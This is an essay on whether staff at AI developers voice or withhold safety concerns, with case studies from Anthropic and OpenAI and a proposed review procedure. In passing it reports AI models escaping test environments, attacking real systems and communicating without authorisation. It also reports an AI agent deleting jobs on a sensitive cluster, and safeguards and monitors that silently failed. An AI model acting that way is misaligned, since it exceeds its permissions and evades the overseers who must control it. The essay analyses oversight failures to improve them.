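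METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It warned that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form. The follow-up also shows that Anthropic knew who had given which answer, so the survey lacked the protection of a secret ballot.

Contacting only these five could have biased the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 of 16 people think a model meets a threshold and 12 think it doesn't. A quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then say the model meets the threshold, but three of them misread the question. If the company asks only these six what they meant, those three correct themselves and the count falls to three, although four people think the model meets the threshold.

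The true number is four, but nobody contacts the fourth person, because she mistakenly gave the reassuring answer. The follow-up makes the count more accurate in this example, but it can only make the model look less capable. Asking everyone to confirm their answers would remove this bias.

The wording was a bigger problem because the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would produce the same unanimous result as 16 who put it at 1%. A company might reasonably carry on at 1% but should be alarmed at 40%.

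A sample of 16 is also small. If 17% of a large workforce believed that the model met the threshold, the chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is:

(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 5%

So even if 16 employees had sincerely and immediately answered "no", about one in six of all employees could still have disagreed. The real uncertainty is greater because Anthropic did not choose its sample at random.

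METR recommended surveying more people and describing how long each had used the model and with what access. It wanted the survey to include an answer option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or to let people give any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and a table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could encourage employees to understate what the model could do.

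Even with better questions, employees can answer candidly and still be wrong. METR has run experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity, and based on that experience it doubts that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. The survey therefore seems to have been a weak argument for a correct conclusion, and a company could easily mistake such a survey for a method that works.

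METR (2026) published its criticisms on 8 May, about a month after Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the February report didn't cover. By August, the survey question had become harder to answer. thezvi (2026) says in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that month's report, that substantial numbers of engineers were beginning to think AI could replace junior staff within several months. When opinions are divided, the result could depend on who is asked again.

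### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use kept its filters against biological weapons switched off on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models to provide training feedback. TNW reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, also explains that the setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Reviewers therefore received no warnings.

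Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

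It is unclear from published accounts of the report whether any employee knew about the gap before April. Someone may have known and kept quiet. Or one person may have known what the setting did and another that the contractors' traffic used it, with neither having a reason to tell the other. This would be a hidden profile in which each piece of information looked harmless on its own. It is also possible that the people who chose the setting forgot about it and nobody checked.

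The red-teaming transcripts suggest that people trying to get dangerous biological information out of a model could have noticed that no filter ever stopped them. But they might reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had turned the filters off on purpose so they could test the model itself. When people have an innocent explanation like this for what they notice, it doesn't feel like a concern to them.

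Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February Risk Report. If someone who knew the platforms pointed this out at the time, it didn't change the published report. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the biological risk in February from "very low" to "low".

The August report describes other, similar faults. thezvi describes filters that were meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of the training data. Someone had set them up wrongly, and they failed for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Anthropic partly blamed poor communication between teams. In another case, an AI agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

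Speaking freely would have helped in these cases only if someone had already noticed the failing safeguard. The more obvious remedy is to test safeguards regularly, for instance by sending a forbidden request through each platform to see whether the filter blocks it.

### What people saw before July

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic began searching its own test records. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. US Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in August to ask about the incidents, and wrote again on 2 September because he considered the reply insufficient.

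In the second letter, Casar (2026) says that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. He asks again whether anyone at Anthropic, or at an outside firm called Irregular, saw anything unusual in the test environments before 23 July, such as unexpected network traffic. He says the company did not address this question when he first asked it. He also asks who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the logs, and complains that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it of such an incident, or explained when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders.

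Few other outsiders have asked so directly about the kind of silence that concerns Sunstein. The answer would show whether Anthropic lacked a check or had employees who saw something and did not report it. But Casar is a critic describing a reply he disliked, and an unanswered question is not evidence that someone knew.

The evidence about OpenAI is stronger. Casar writes that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of this. OpenAI disclosed the failure on 21 July, about eight weeks later.

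This resembles the Columbia case, in which people lower down had information that did not reach the top in a useful form. However, Columbia's engineers were worried, while OpenAI's team may have thought the communication was a minor fault. If so, a promise not to punish dissent would have made no difference. A rule that staff must report any unauthorised communication would apply even if they did not think it was important.

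Anthropic responded mainly with better checks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of how staff use AI agents, and new practices for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards. These measures should make the company less dependent on an employee happening to notice something, but somebody still has to recognise that an alert matters and pass it on.

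### When silence was in the contract

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from criticising the company and from disclosing that the restriction existed. People who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity. It dropped the restriction from its standard agreement and released most former employees from it.

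A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Some former employees may have said nothing because of the agreement and others because they had no complaint, and outsiders could not tell which. The lack of public criticism from former staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let people criticise them over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and to protect staff who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are too narrow because those laws focus on illegal activity,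 and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

All the letter's signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They evidently thought signing openly could harm them, though they may have misjudged how the company would react. The letter is evidence of fear as well as disagreement, but thirteen signatures are too few to show how common either was.

Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts some of their reasons. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that his team had not received all the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Miles Brundage, a senior adviser, said that no frontier developer was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that he was leaving partly because of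 limits on what he could publish. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) quotes a former researcher who said that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

Leike's account suggests that leaders heard his concerns and chose other priorities. People who resign can speak more freely than those who stay, but they aren't typical of staff, and they may remember a disagreement in whatever way best justifies leaving. Leike also joined Anthropic, a competitor, soon after he resigned. None of this shows that he is wrong, and his complaint about missing computing power is more specific than one about a general loss of trust.

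In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher also announced that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, according to WDBO (2026).

### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and that senior people in existing teams had taken over its work. In an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the company's head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that the company divided the work among several leaders, but disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists.

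According to TNW, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Nobody appears to have lost a job. TNW also gives an argument for dividing the work: a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit with the engineers see problems sooner. But dividing the work may leave no team with a view of all the risks, and it may put the people who judge a model in the teams that want to ship it.

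A safety specialist who works with the engineers may hear about an odd test result the day it appears, so less information is lost in handovers. But if she objects to a release, she delays the work of colleagues she sees every day. A separate team can object more easily, although it may learn of the problem late. Reporting to a head of safety might give specialists some independence from the engineers, but only if that person can protect them and has a say in the release.

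OpenAI slowed its next model in early August after finding that the model had reached a critical level of cyber capability, so the company could still act on a serious test result after the change. TNW notes that OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision, so we can't tell from this case which arrangement works better.

Frequent reorganisation may do more harm than either arrangement. OpenAI removed one head of Preparedness in July 2024, and his successor had left the role by the following April. A spokesperson told Obsolete that by then several teams shared the work. Another head arrived in February 2026 and kept the role for about five months. An employee with a doubt has to know whom to tell and what the company has promised, and without that knowledge could fail to notice a broken promise. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard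 to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

None of this proves that staff objected to a decision and were overruled. The Financial Times reports that repeated reshuffles have frustrated staff, but people can dislike a reorganisation for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Two dozen sources

In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some feared executives would choose profits over safety, and employees at more than one company thought their leaders no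 longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

Readers can't tell from the number of sources how many employees agree with them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two companies have 5,000 technical staff and 25 of them talk to a reporter. Readers still wouldn't know how many of the other 4,975 agree with those 25.

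| Share of doubters who talk to the reporter | Number of doubters | Share of staff who have doubts |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 | 50% |

Satisfied staff have little reason to call a journalist, so reporters will hear from too few of them. Staff with concerns may also stay silent, because they are frightened or because they own shares that would lose value if the public thought their company's models were too dangerous to sell. Nobody knows whether press accounts overstate or understate dissent as a result.

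Mills's sources also described what their colleagues think. But people tend to discuss their doubts with those who share them, so these sources may overestimate how widespread the doubts are, or underestimate it if doubters at their company hide their views. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would be much better evidence, if employees believed it was anonymous.

The article is good evidence that debate is happening. If staff are openly arguing about whether to stop training models, they are not hiding their most serious concern from each other. But speaking up is easier when you agree with the boss. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, but he was quoting an essay by the chief executive. A harder test of the company's openness would be an employee publicly saying that the chief executive was wrong, whether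 for overstating the danger or understating it.

It is less clear whether the debate changes decisions. Anthropic announced its pause in general releases the same month. Amodei may have listened to worried staff, but he might have reached the same view without them.

### Unvoiced, not passed up or overruled

The three ways a concern can fail in a hierarchy don't cover all these cases, because in some of them nobody may have had a concern. In the table, "heard" means the objection reached people who could act on it.

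| Case | Where the concern stopped | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Filters off on Anthropic's feedback platforms | Perhaps nobody had one | Whether anyone knew |
| Anthropic's three test incidents | Unknown | Whether anyone saw anything before 23 July |
| OpenAI's models communicating without authorisation | Not passed up | Whether the team understood what it saw |
| Former OpenAI staff before May 2024 | Possibly unvoiced in public | How many had criticisms to make |
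| Five answers in Anthropic's survey | Heard, then revised or set aside | Whether the respondents really changed their minds |
| METR's doubts about tests that a model can recognise | Heard, not resolved | Whether anyone could have resolved them |
| Anthropic's higher risk rating in August 2026 | Heard; those who wanted "very low" lost | Who argued for what |
| Leike's complaints at OpenAI | Heard and overruled, by his account | How OpenAI's leaders saw the choice |
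| Staff doubts reported by Axios | Voiced among colleagues | How many share them, and whether leaders will act |

None of these is a confirmed case of an employee who knew something important about a model and kept it from colleagues. The lack of confirmed cases could mean that such silence is rare, or that it is common but goes undetected. The exit agreements and anonymous signatures show that some people had reasons to keep quiet, but not that anyone withheld a fact that would have changed a safety review.

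Casar's question could produce better evidence than another round of interviews, because messages and network logs have dates. A message from before 23 July in which someone at Anthropic or Irregular mentioned strange traffic would show that a person had noticed it, whom they told and what happened next. Finding no such message would be less informative, because somebody could have noticed the traffic and decided not to write about it.

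## How a developer differs from a court or committee

Sunstein's argument still relies on evidence from judges, drug experts and students, who work under different conditions from AI developers' employees, because there is no confirmed case of such an employee hiding an important fact. The table compares an American federal appeals panel, an FDA advisory committee and a developer's safety review based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules.

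| | Federal appeals panel | FDA advisory committee | Developer's safety review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Three judges; two decide | Every voting member, but only to advise | Nobody; executives decide |
| Job security | Life tenure | A fixed term, or one meeting for temporary members | Most American employers can dismiss staff at will, though company rules bar retaliation |
| Pay | A salary that Congress can't cut | A modest government fee, whichever way members vote | Salary and shares, whose value depends on the company |
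| How members are chosen | The president appoints judges and the Senate confirms them; courts assign panels more or less at random | The FDA picks outside experts and screens them for conflicts of interest | The company hires people who chose to apply |
| Dissents | Judges can write and publish them | Members state theirs aloud, and the FDA publishes transcripts | At Anthropic, written comments go to the board and the Trust; the company decides what to publish |
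| Reasons | Usually a written opinion, often short in easy cases | Members explain their votes after the tally | Anthropic explains its decision but needn't answer each objection |
| Deadlines | Rarely fixed | Usually a one-day meeting | Launch dates and, at Anthropic, a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Secrecy | Private deliberations, public filings and rulings | Mostly public, with closed sessions for trade secrets | Mostly confidential |
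| Who can reverse the decision | The full court or the Supreme Court | The FDA, which needn't follow the advice | OpenAI's board; at Anthropic, the chief executive and RSO normally have the last word |

### Persuading without a vote

On a three-judge panel, a judge who convinces one colleague has a majority. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, so an evaluator could convince every colleague and still be overruled. In the earlier example, a majority of nine independent reviewers was right 86% of the time. An executive who hears all nine and follows the majority is right just as often, but one who relies on a single trusted adviser is right only 67% of the time, however many others wrote down their views.

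A single decision-maker can also act on one person's dissent. If eight reviewers call a model safe and the ninth produces a log of a safeguard failing, an executive can stop the release at once, whereas a judge with the best argument on a panel can still lose by two votes to one. So a hierarchy can serve a dissenter with hard evidence better than a vote would, provided the executive listens. It is worse for a dissenter who can offer only a judgement, because the executive doesn't have to count that judgement as a panel would count a vote.

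### Speaking up to a boss

Researchers who study companies call speaking up at work "employee voice" and use "psychological safety" to mean the belief that speaking up will not be punished. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their mistakes.

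Employees commonly keep concerns from their bosses. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 85% of the 40 employees interviewed said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. That figure includes people who felt this only once, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often staff keep quiet in any one review.

Frazier and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people. They found a correlation of about 0.5 between psychological safety and sharing information, which is strong for this kind of research. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the chance that someone who feels safer than most also shares more than most is:

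1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π = 2/3

For someone who feels less safe than most, the chance is one in three. Making people feel safe would not necessarily double what they share, because many of the studies used surveys in which the same people described both their feelings and their behaviour, and people may feel safe because they have spoken up before without trouble.

Managers seem to have some influence over whether employees speak up. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas, partly because they felt safer, and the link was strongest among the best performers. But employees who expect to be penalized for a challenge may be right. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, found that managers rated people who challenged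 existing practice as worse performers than people who supported it, and were less likely to back their ideas.

A promise not to punish dissent addresses only part of the problem. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, found that psychological safety is more closely related to whether people hold back, while believing they can have an impact is more closely related to whether they speak up. This fits the Starliner engineers, who had little fear of retaliation but saw no point in arguing.

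Hierarchy has benefits too. *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams* (Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) examined 30,625 Himalayan climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died. The pattern held for groups but not for solo climbers, which suggests that it has to do with how people work together. But countries differ in many other ways, and a mountaineering team is a loose analogy for a company.

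All of this research concerns people who have bosses, so in that respect it applies better to a developer than judges' voting records do. However, surveys and interviews rarely show whether the concerns people kept to themselves were correct.

### What staff shares reward

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026) puts the staff's combined holdings at about $232 billion, or an average of roughly $44 million across 5,300 employees, in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*.

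EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) bases that average on the shares behind staff options and restricted stock, valued at the offer price of $83. It doesn't subtract tax or what employees must pay to exercise their options. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, so recent recruits probably hold much less than the average.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026), and in August its finance chief told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). That month OpenAI also completed a sale of about $7 billion of shares held by current and former staff, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion (李, *IPO前再套现*, on the Chinese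 financial site Wallstreetcn).

| Developer | Stock-market position in early December 2026 | What the shares depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Almost entirely its AI business |
| OpenAI | Unlisted; expects to list in 2027 | Almost entirely its AI business |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a long-listed company | All of Alphabet's businesses, including a stake in Anthropic |
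| Meta | Long listed | Mainly advertising |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | Rockets and satellites as well as AI |

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that SpaceX owns xAI. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Delaying one model would probably affect Anthropic's shares more than Alphabet's or Meta's, so the same objection would cost an Anthropic employee more.

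Participants in the urn experiments disclosed more when their pay depended on the group being right. Staff shares also tie pay to a group outcome, but that outcome is the company's valuation rather than the accuracy of its risk judgments.

Imagine an evaluator with $10 million of shares who knows of a flaw in a model. Delaying the release would lower the share price by 2%, and a serious incident after release would lower it by 30%. The delay would therefore cost her $200,000 and the incident $3 million. Her shares give her a reason to ask for the delay only if the chance of an incident is above:

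$200,000 / $3,000,000 ≈ 6.7%

If the incident would instead kill thousands of people and bankrupt the company, she still couldn't lose more than her $10 million, so the threshold would fall only to 2%. At a 1% chance of such a disaster, she would still have a financial reason to go ahead, although few people outside the company would accept that risk. Shares give staff a reason to prevent ordinary scandals, but they work worst for rare and extreme harms, because most of the loss falls on people who own no shares.

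The rules on when employees can sell their stock add to the pressure. Fore reports that non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their Anthropic stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company announces its 2026 results. The company will presumably announce those results early in 2027, soon after Amodei decides in January whether to extend the pause in releases. Staff who advise him will know that a longer pause could lower the price at which they sell.

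Insider-trading law gives employees a subtler reason not to put safety concerns in writing. An employee who knows of an unpublished safety failure serious enough to move the share price generally may not sell her shares until the company discloses the failure. This restriction applies even if she tells no one, but a memo in her name would prove that she knew.

Several things weaken the financial incentive that shares create. Anthropic has tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money, according to Fore, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge only partly helps, because a founder who wants to fund good causes also has a reason to want a high share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' interests against its mission. This lets directors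 put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't give employees a say in whether they do.

Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company but sets no such condition for the employees who draft and criticise Risk Reports. Excluding every shareholder from internal review would leave almost nobody to do it, so it is more realistic to give some weight to people who hold no shares.

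### Who joins and who leaves

A developer's staff chose their employer, and many share its belief that building powerful AI carefully is better than leaving it to others. People who think nobody should build it rarely apply.

Who joins a company or project affects the range of views in its safety reviews. Imagine five equally large groups of researchers who put the chance of a catastrophe from some project at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. Their average estimate is 9.6%. If the most worried group refuses to work on the project, the average among those who remain is 4.5%. Even if everyone who remains is candid, the company will hear an estimate less than half as high. A company that recruited mainly worried people would have the opposite bias. In both cases, encouraging staff to speak does not recover the views of people who never joined.

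Shared purpose can still help a dissenter. Someone who joined to reduce the danger from AI has a reason to raise a problem even when doing so costs her money, and she can present her objection as loyalty to the mission. But shared purpose can also make her trust her colleagues too readily. People more easily suspect a careless company of cutting corners than one whose staff all say they are there to prevent a disaster.

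Skilled AI researchers can also find other jobs, so they have less reason to fear dismissal than most employees. Many are rich enough not to need a job. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). A researcher with savings and several job offers has some of the freedom to dissent that an appeals judge has.

But people who can leave easily may do so instead of arguing. Albert Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, called these two responses exit and voice. The threat of leaving can make a complaint more persuasive, but if the most worried people leave, those who remain are less likely to object. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raises the possibility that Anthropic's newly rich staff will leave. If the worried ones leave first, future safety reviews would probably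 draw fewer objections.

Resigning can be a form of dissent. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly in September 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) links the alarm that followed to a statement by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that safety concerns made it a bad time to list. Safety may only partly explain the delay, because OpenAI's finance chief had already mentioned 2027 to staff in August. Even so, a rival's chief executive rarely responds to an objection raised in an internal meeting. But having left, Coxon can no longer comment on Anthropic's drafts.

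Competition also makes dissent harder. A judge who doubts a line of reasoning can read how other courts handled the question, but an evaluator who gets an odd test result usually can't ask a friend at another developer about it, because the result may reveal what her company is building. With fewer people to help her judge whether her worry is reasonable, she is more likely to drop it. Yet the same secrecy makes her more valuable, because outsiders can't supply what she knows.

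Anthropic relies on employees who see the unredacted Risk Report to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. An employee who does so has to persuade only one of four parties: the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust. A successful objection rarely has a fixed consequence, but here outside review becomes compulsory if any of the four agrees and the report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research.

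### Are the concerns already loud enough?

Sunstein's remedy of seeking dissent might address the wrong problem. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already tell each other, and Mills, that their unreleased models are too dangerous to release. In July, the site that published 李's article ran a headline about employees of both companies jointly urging the United States to control the speed of AI development. The problem may be that executives have heard these worries, but the staff who hold them lack the authority to act.

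Whether this is right depends on where most concerns get lost. The chance that a valid concern changes a decision is the chance that someone voices it, times the chance that it then reaches the person who decides, times the chance that she acts on it. If these are 90%, 80% and 20%, the result is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 14%

Getting staff to voice every valid concern would raise the overall chance that such a concern leads to action only to 16%, while doubling the chance that the executive acts would raise it to 29%. But if staff voiced only 30% of valid concerns, tripling that share would triple the overall chance. Nobody has measured these chances at a developer.

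The public alarm is also weak evidence about the first number. Someone can freely say that AI is moving too fast, which is a respectable opinion at these companies, yet never mention that a particular test used the wrong setting, because that may embarrass a colleague. And if people speak up when they expect to have an impact, giving reviewers more power should also lead them to share more of what they know. The objection is therefore a good reason to combine Sunstein's advice with some formal authority for reviewers, rather than to drop it.

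### Like-minded safety teams

Safety teams are prone to group polarization themselves, so amplifying their dissent might make a company's reviews more extreme without making them more accurate.

Sunstein's theory implies that safety teams need their own dissenters. The equivalent of a lone judge from the other party might be an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated and can explain why an alarming test result has an ordinary cause. The company as a whole may need someone who doubts that it should build the model at all. Such people rarely work there, so it will probably have to find them outside the company.

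### Dissent as cover

A company might also appoint a critic so that it looks careful. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed escalating the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson (1968), a former official, describes how the Johnson administration made Ball its in-house devil's advocate. Officials asked him to speak from time to time. He felt he had done his duty, they felt they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued.

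The example is troubling because Ball was already a sincere critic, so choosing one would not have helped. His colleagues knew in advance what he would say and did not have to respond. A developer could treat its most worried researcher the same way.

Still, Ball's memos left historians a record of what the administration had heard. A company that wants a critic only for appearances takes a risk when it lets the critic put objections in writing, especially if directors or outside assessors later compare them with what happened. The remedy is to make the objections specific enough that someone can check whether the company dealt with them. If they never change a test, a safeguard or the schedule, the critic is probably there for show, unless the company was right every time.

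### Delay and false alarms

Constant objections take up time, and most will turn out to be mistaken. Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of what is at stake. Dina reports that its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Together these figures imply third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or $1.3 billion a week.

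If a week's delay to a new model loses the company 5% of a week's revenue, or about $65 million, and one objection in twenty is right, pausing for a week to check each of the twenty would cost $1.3 billion. If the checks reliably caught the real problem, they would be worth it for any failure that did more than $1.3 billion in harm. That is close to California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage, so on these assumptions pausing for every objection is roughly worthwhile to prevent catastrophes but far too expensive for minor faults.

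The 5% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out what customers lose while they wait. But it exaggerates the problem, because many objections don't require a pause. If an objection arrives early, staff can rerun a test while other preparations continue. The worst delays come from concerns that people don't raise until the week of the launch, and encouraging dissent should make those less common.

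### Less careful rivals

The last objection is that if a developer listens to its dissenters and holds back alone, it may give the lead to a company that ignores its own. Anthropic's policy makes a version of this argument but adds that the situation has not yet arisen.

Suppose the leading model determines the danger to the world. A developer believes its next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if it waits, a careless rival will take the lead with a model that has a 3% chance. Going ahead then looks safer. But if an evaluator knows of a fault that raises the risk from the developer's model to 5%, going ahead is more dangerous, and an executive who does so to protect the world from the rival makes it less safe. Competition therefore makes accurate information about a company's own model more important. It affects how the company should act on a concern, but gives the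 company no reason to avoid hearing one.

Staff should also be wary of the argument because it is convenient. Employees at every developer can believe that they are the careful ones, and this belief favors the same decision as their shares do. A dissenter can sometimes use the comparison with competitors to argue for stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could adopt it at a similar cost, though it does not necessarily promise to delay a model in the meantime.

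Encouraging dissent doesn't help much when a fault has no quick fix and a rival really is about to overtake the company. Even if staff are completely candid, executives must still choose between going ahead despite the fault and falling behind, because no one inside the company can make its competitors wait. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers. A company could then act on its staff's warnings without losing ground to a competitor that had ignored the same ones.

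## A review procedure meant to bring out withheld concerns

Sunstein offered general suggestions for better group decisions but no specific procedure, so the one below is invented. It assumes twelve reviewers with three weeks to judge whether a developer should release a model or start using it internally. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts ranges from good to almost none.

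1. Each reviewer receives the full test results and writes down a private judgment before any discussion.
2. A facilitator shows everyone all the judgments and reasons at the same moment, without names.
3. The chair asks each reviewer what he or she knows that the others may not.
4. Reviewers who really disagree with the draft conclusion get time and computing power to attack it.
5. Dissents go unedited to the executive who decides and to the board.
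6. The executive answers each dissent in writing before deciding.
7. Any reviewer can delay the decision briefly so that someone can run a specified test.
8. The company later compares the reviewers' forecasts with what happened.

The company would have to do this for every major decision, including those that nobody doubts. Sunstein cites a Senate committee's finding that American intelligence agencies had red teams and devil's advocates before the Iraq war but didn't use them, because the agencies were so sure that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

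### Writing before talking

Each reviewer writes on a private form the probability that the model has a serious fault, the main reason for that figure and a test result that would change it. Someone who writes before hearing anyone else can't join a cascade. This part of the procedure has the best support, from the theory, the urn experiments and the FDA's voting records.

However, the evidence that writing first reduces conformity is stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions. Sunstein reports that the Delphi method has been more accurate than open discussion in several settings, but that open discussion did better on general-knowledge questions, apparently because people corrected each other's mistakes. The reviewers therefore still need to meet. Writing first also achieves little if they have spent the past month discussing the model in the same chat channel.

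Showing all the forms at once prevents the first speaker from setting the tone. But in a group of twelve, reviewers who expect colleagues to recognise them from their answers may leave out the detail that makes an objection useful. They could give that detail to the facilitator privately and decide later whether to share it with the group.

### Asking what only one person knows

Hidden-profile experiments leave little doubt that groups neglect facts known to only one member. The evidence for a remedy is weaker. Sunstein describes an experiment in which groups of three discussed a murder, and each member had extra information about one suspect. The groups' bias towards shared facts fell substantially when the researchers told everyone who was the expert on which suspect, but much less when they only told each member privately that she was an expert. He concedes that the overall effect of assigning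 such roles is "not huge".

The wording of the question may matter too. In another murder-mystery experiment he describes, groups did far better when researchers told them they had enough clues to determine the culprit than when they had to decide who was most likely guilty. People also disclosed much more after a task that called for critical thinking than after one about getting along. A chair might therefore ask "Which result does this draft fail to explain?" rather than "Is everyone comfortable with this draft?"

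An evaluator can't always tell what her colleagues don't know, and she may assume they all realise that a test ran with a shortened time limit. A list of who ran each test, and with what settings, would help her see what they might have missed. Even when she speaks, the others may not take up her point. Sunstein cites a medical team whose most senior doctor stressed facts that only some members had known, and the team emphasised those facts too. A chair may therefore need to repeat what a junior evaluator has said.

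### Critics who mean it

The private forms show who disagrees, so the company doesn't have to assign anyone a view. The facilitator can quietly ask the reviewers furthest from the draft conclusion, in either direction, whether they will spend a week testing their case. Groups in laboratory experiments searched more widely when a dissenter seemed sincere, though no experiment tested anything this thorough.

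A dissenter who agrees to argue her case loses her anonymity. If she declines, someone from outside the company can argue it from her written reasons. An outsider is also the best available critic when all twelve reviewers agree.

Safety engineers can already record criticism of a safety case as "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues propose that a team from varied professions regularly challenge its own argument, record the weaknesses as defeaters and revise the case before outsiders review it. They mention an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch.

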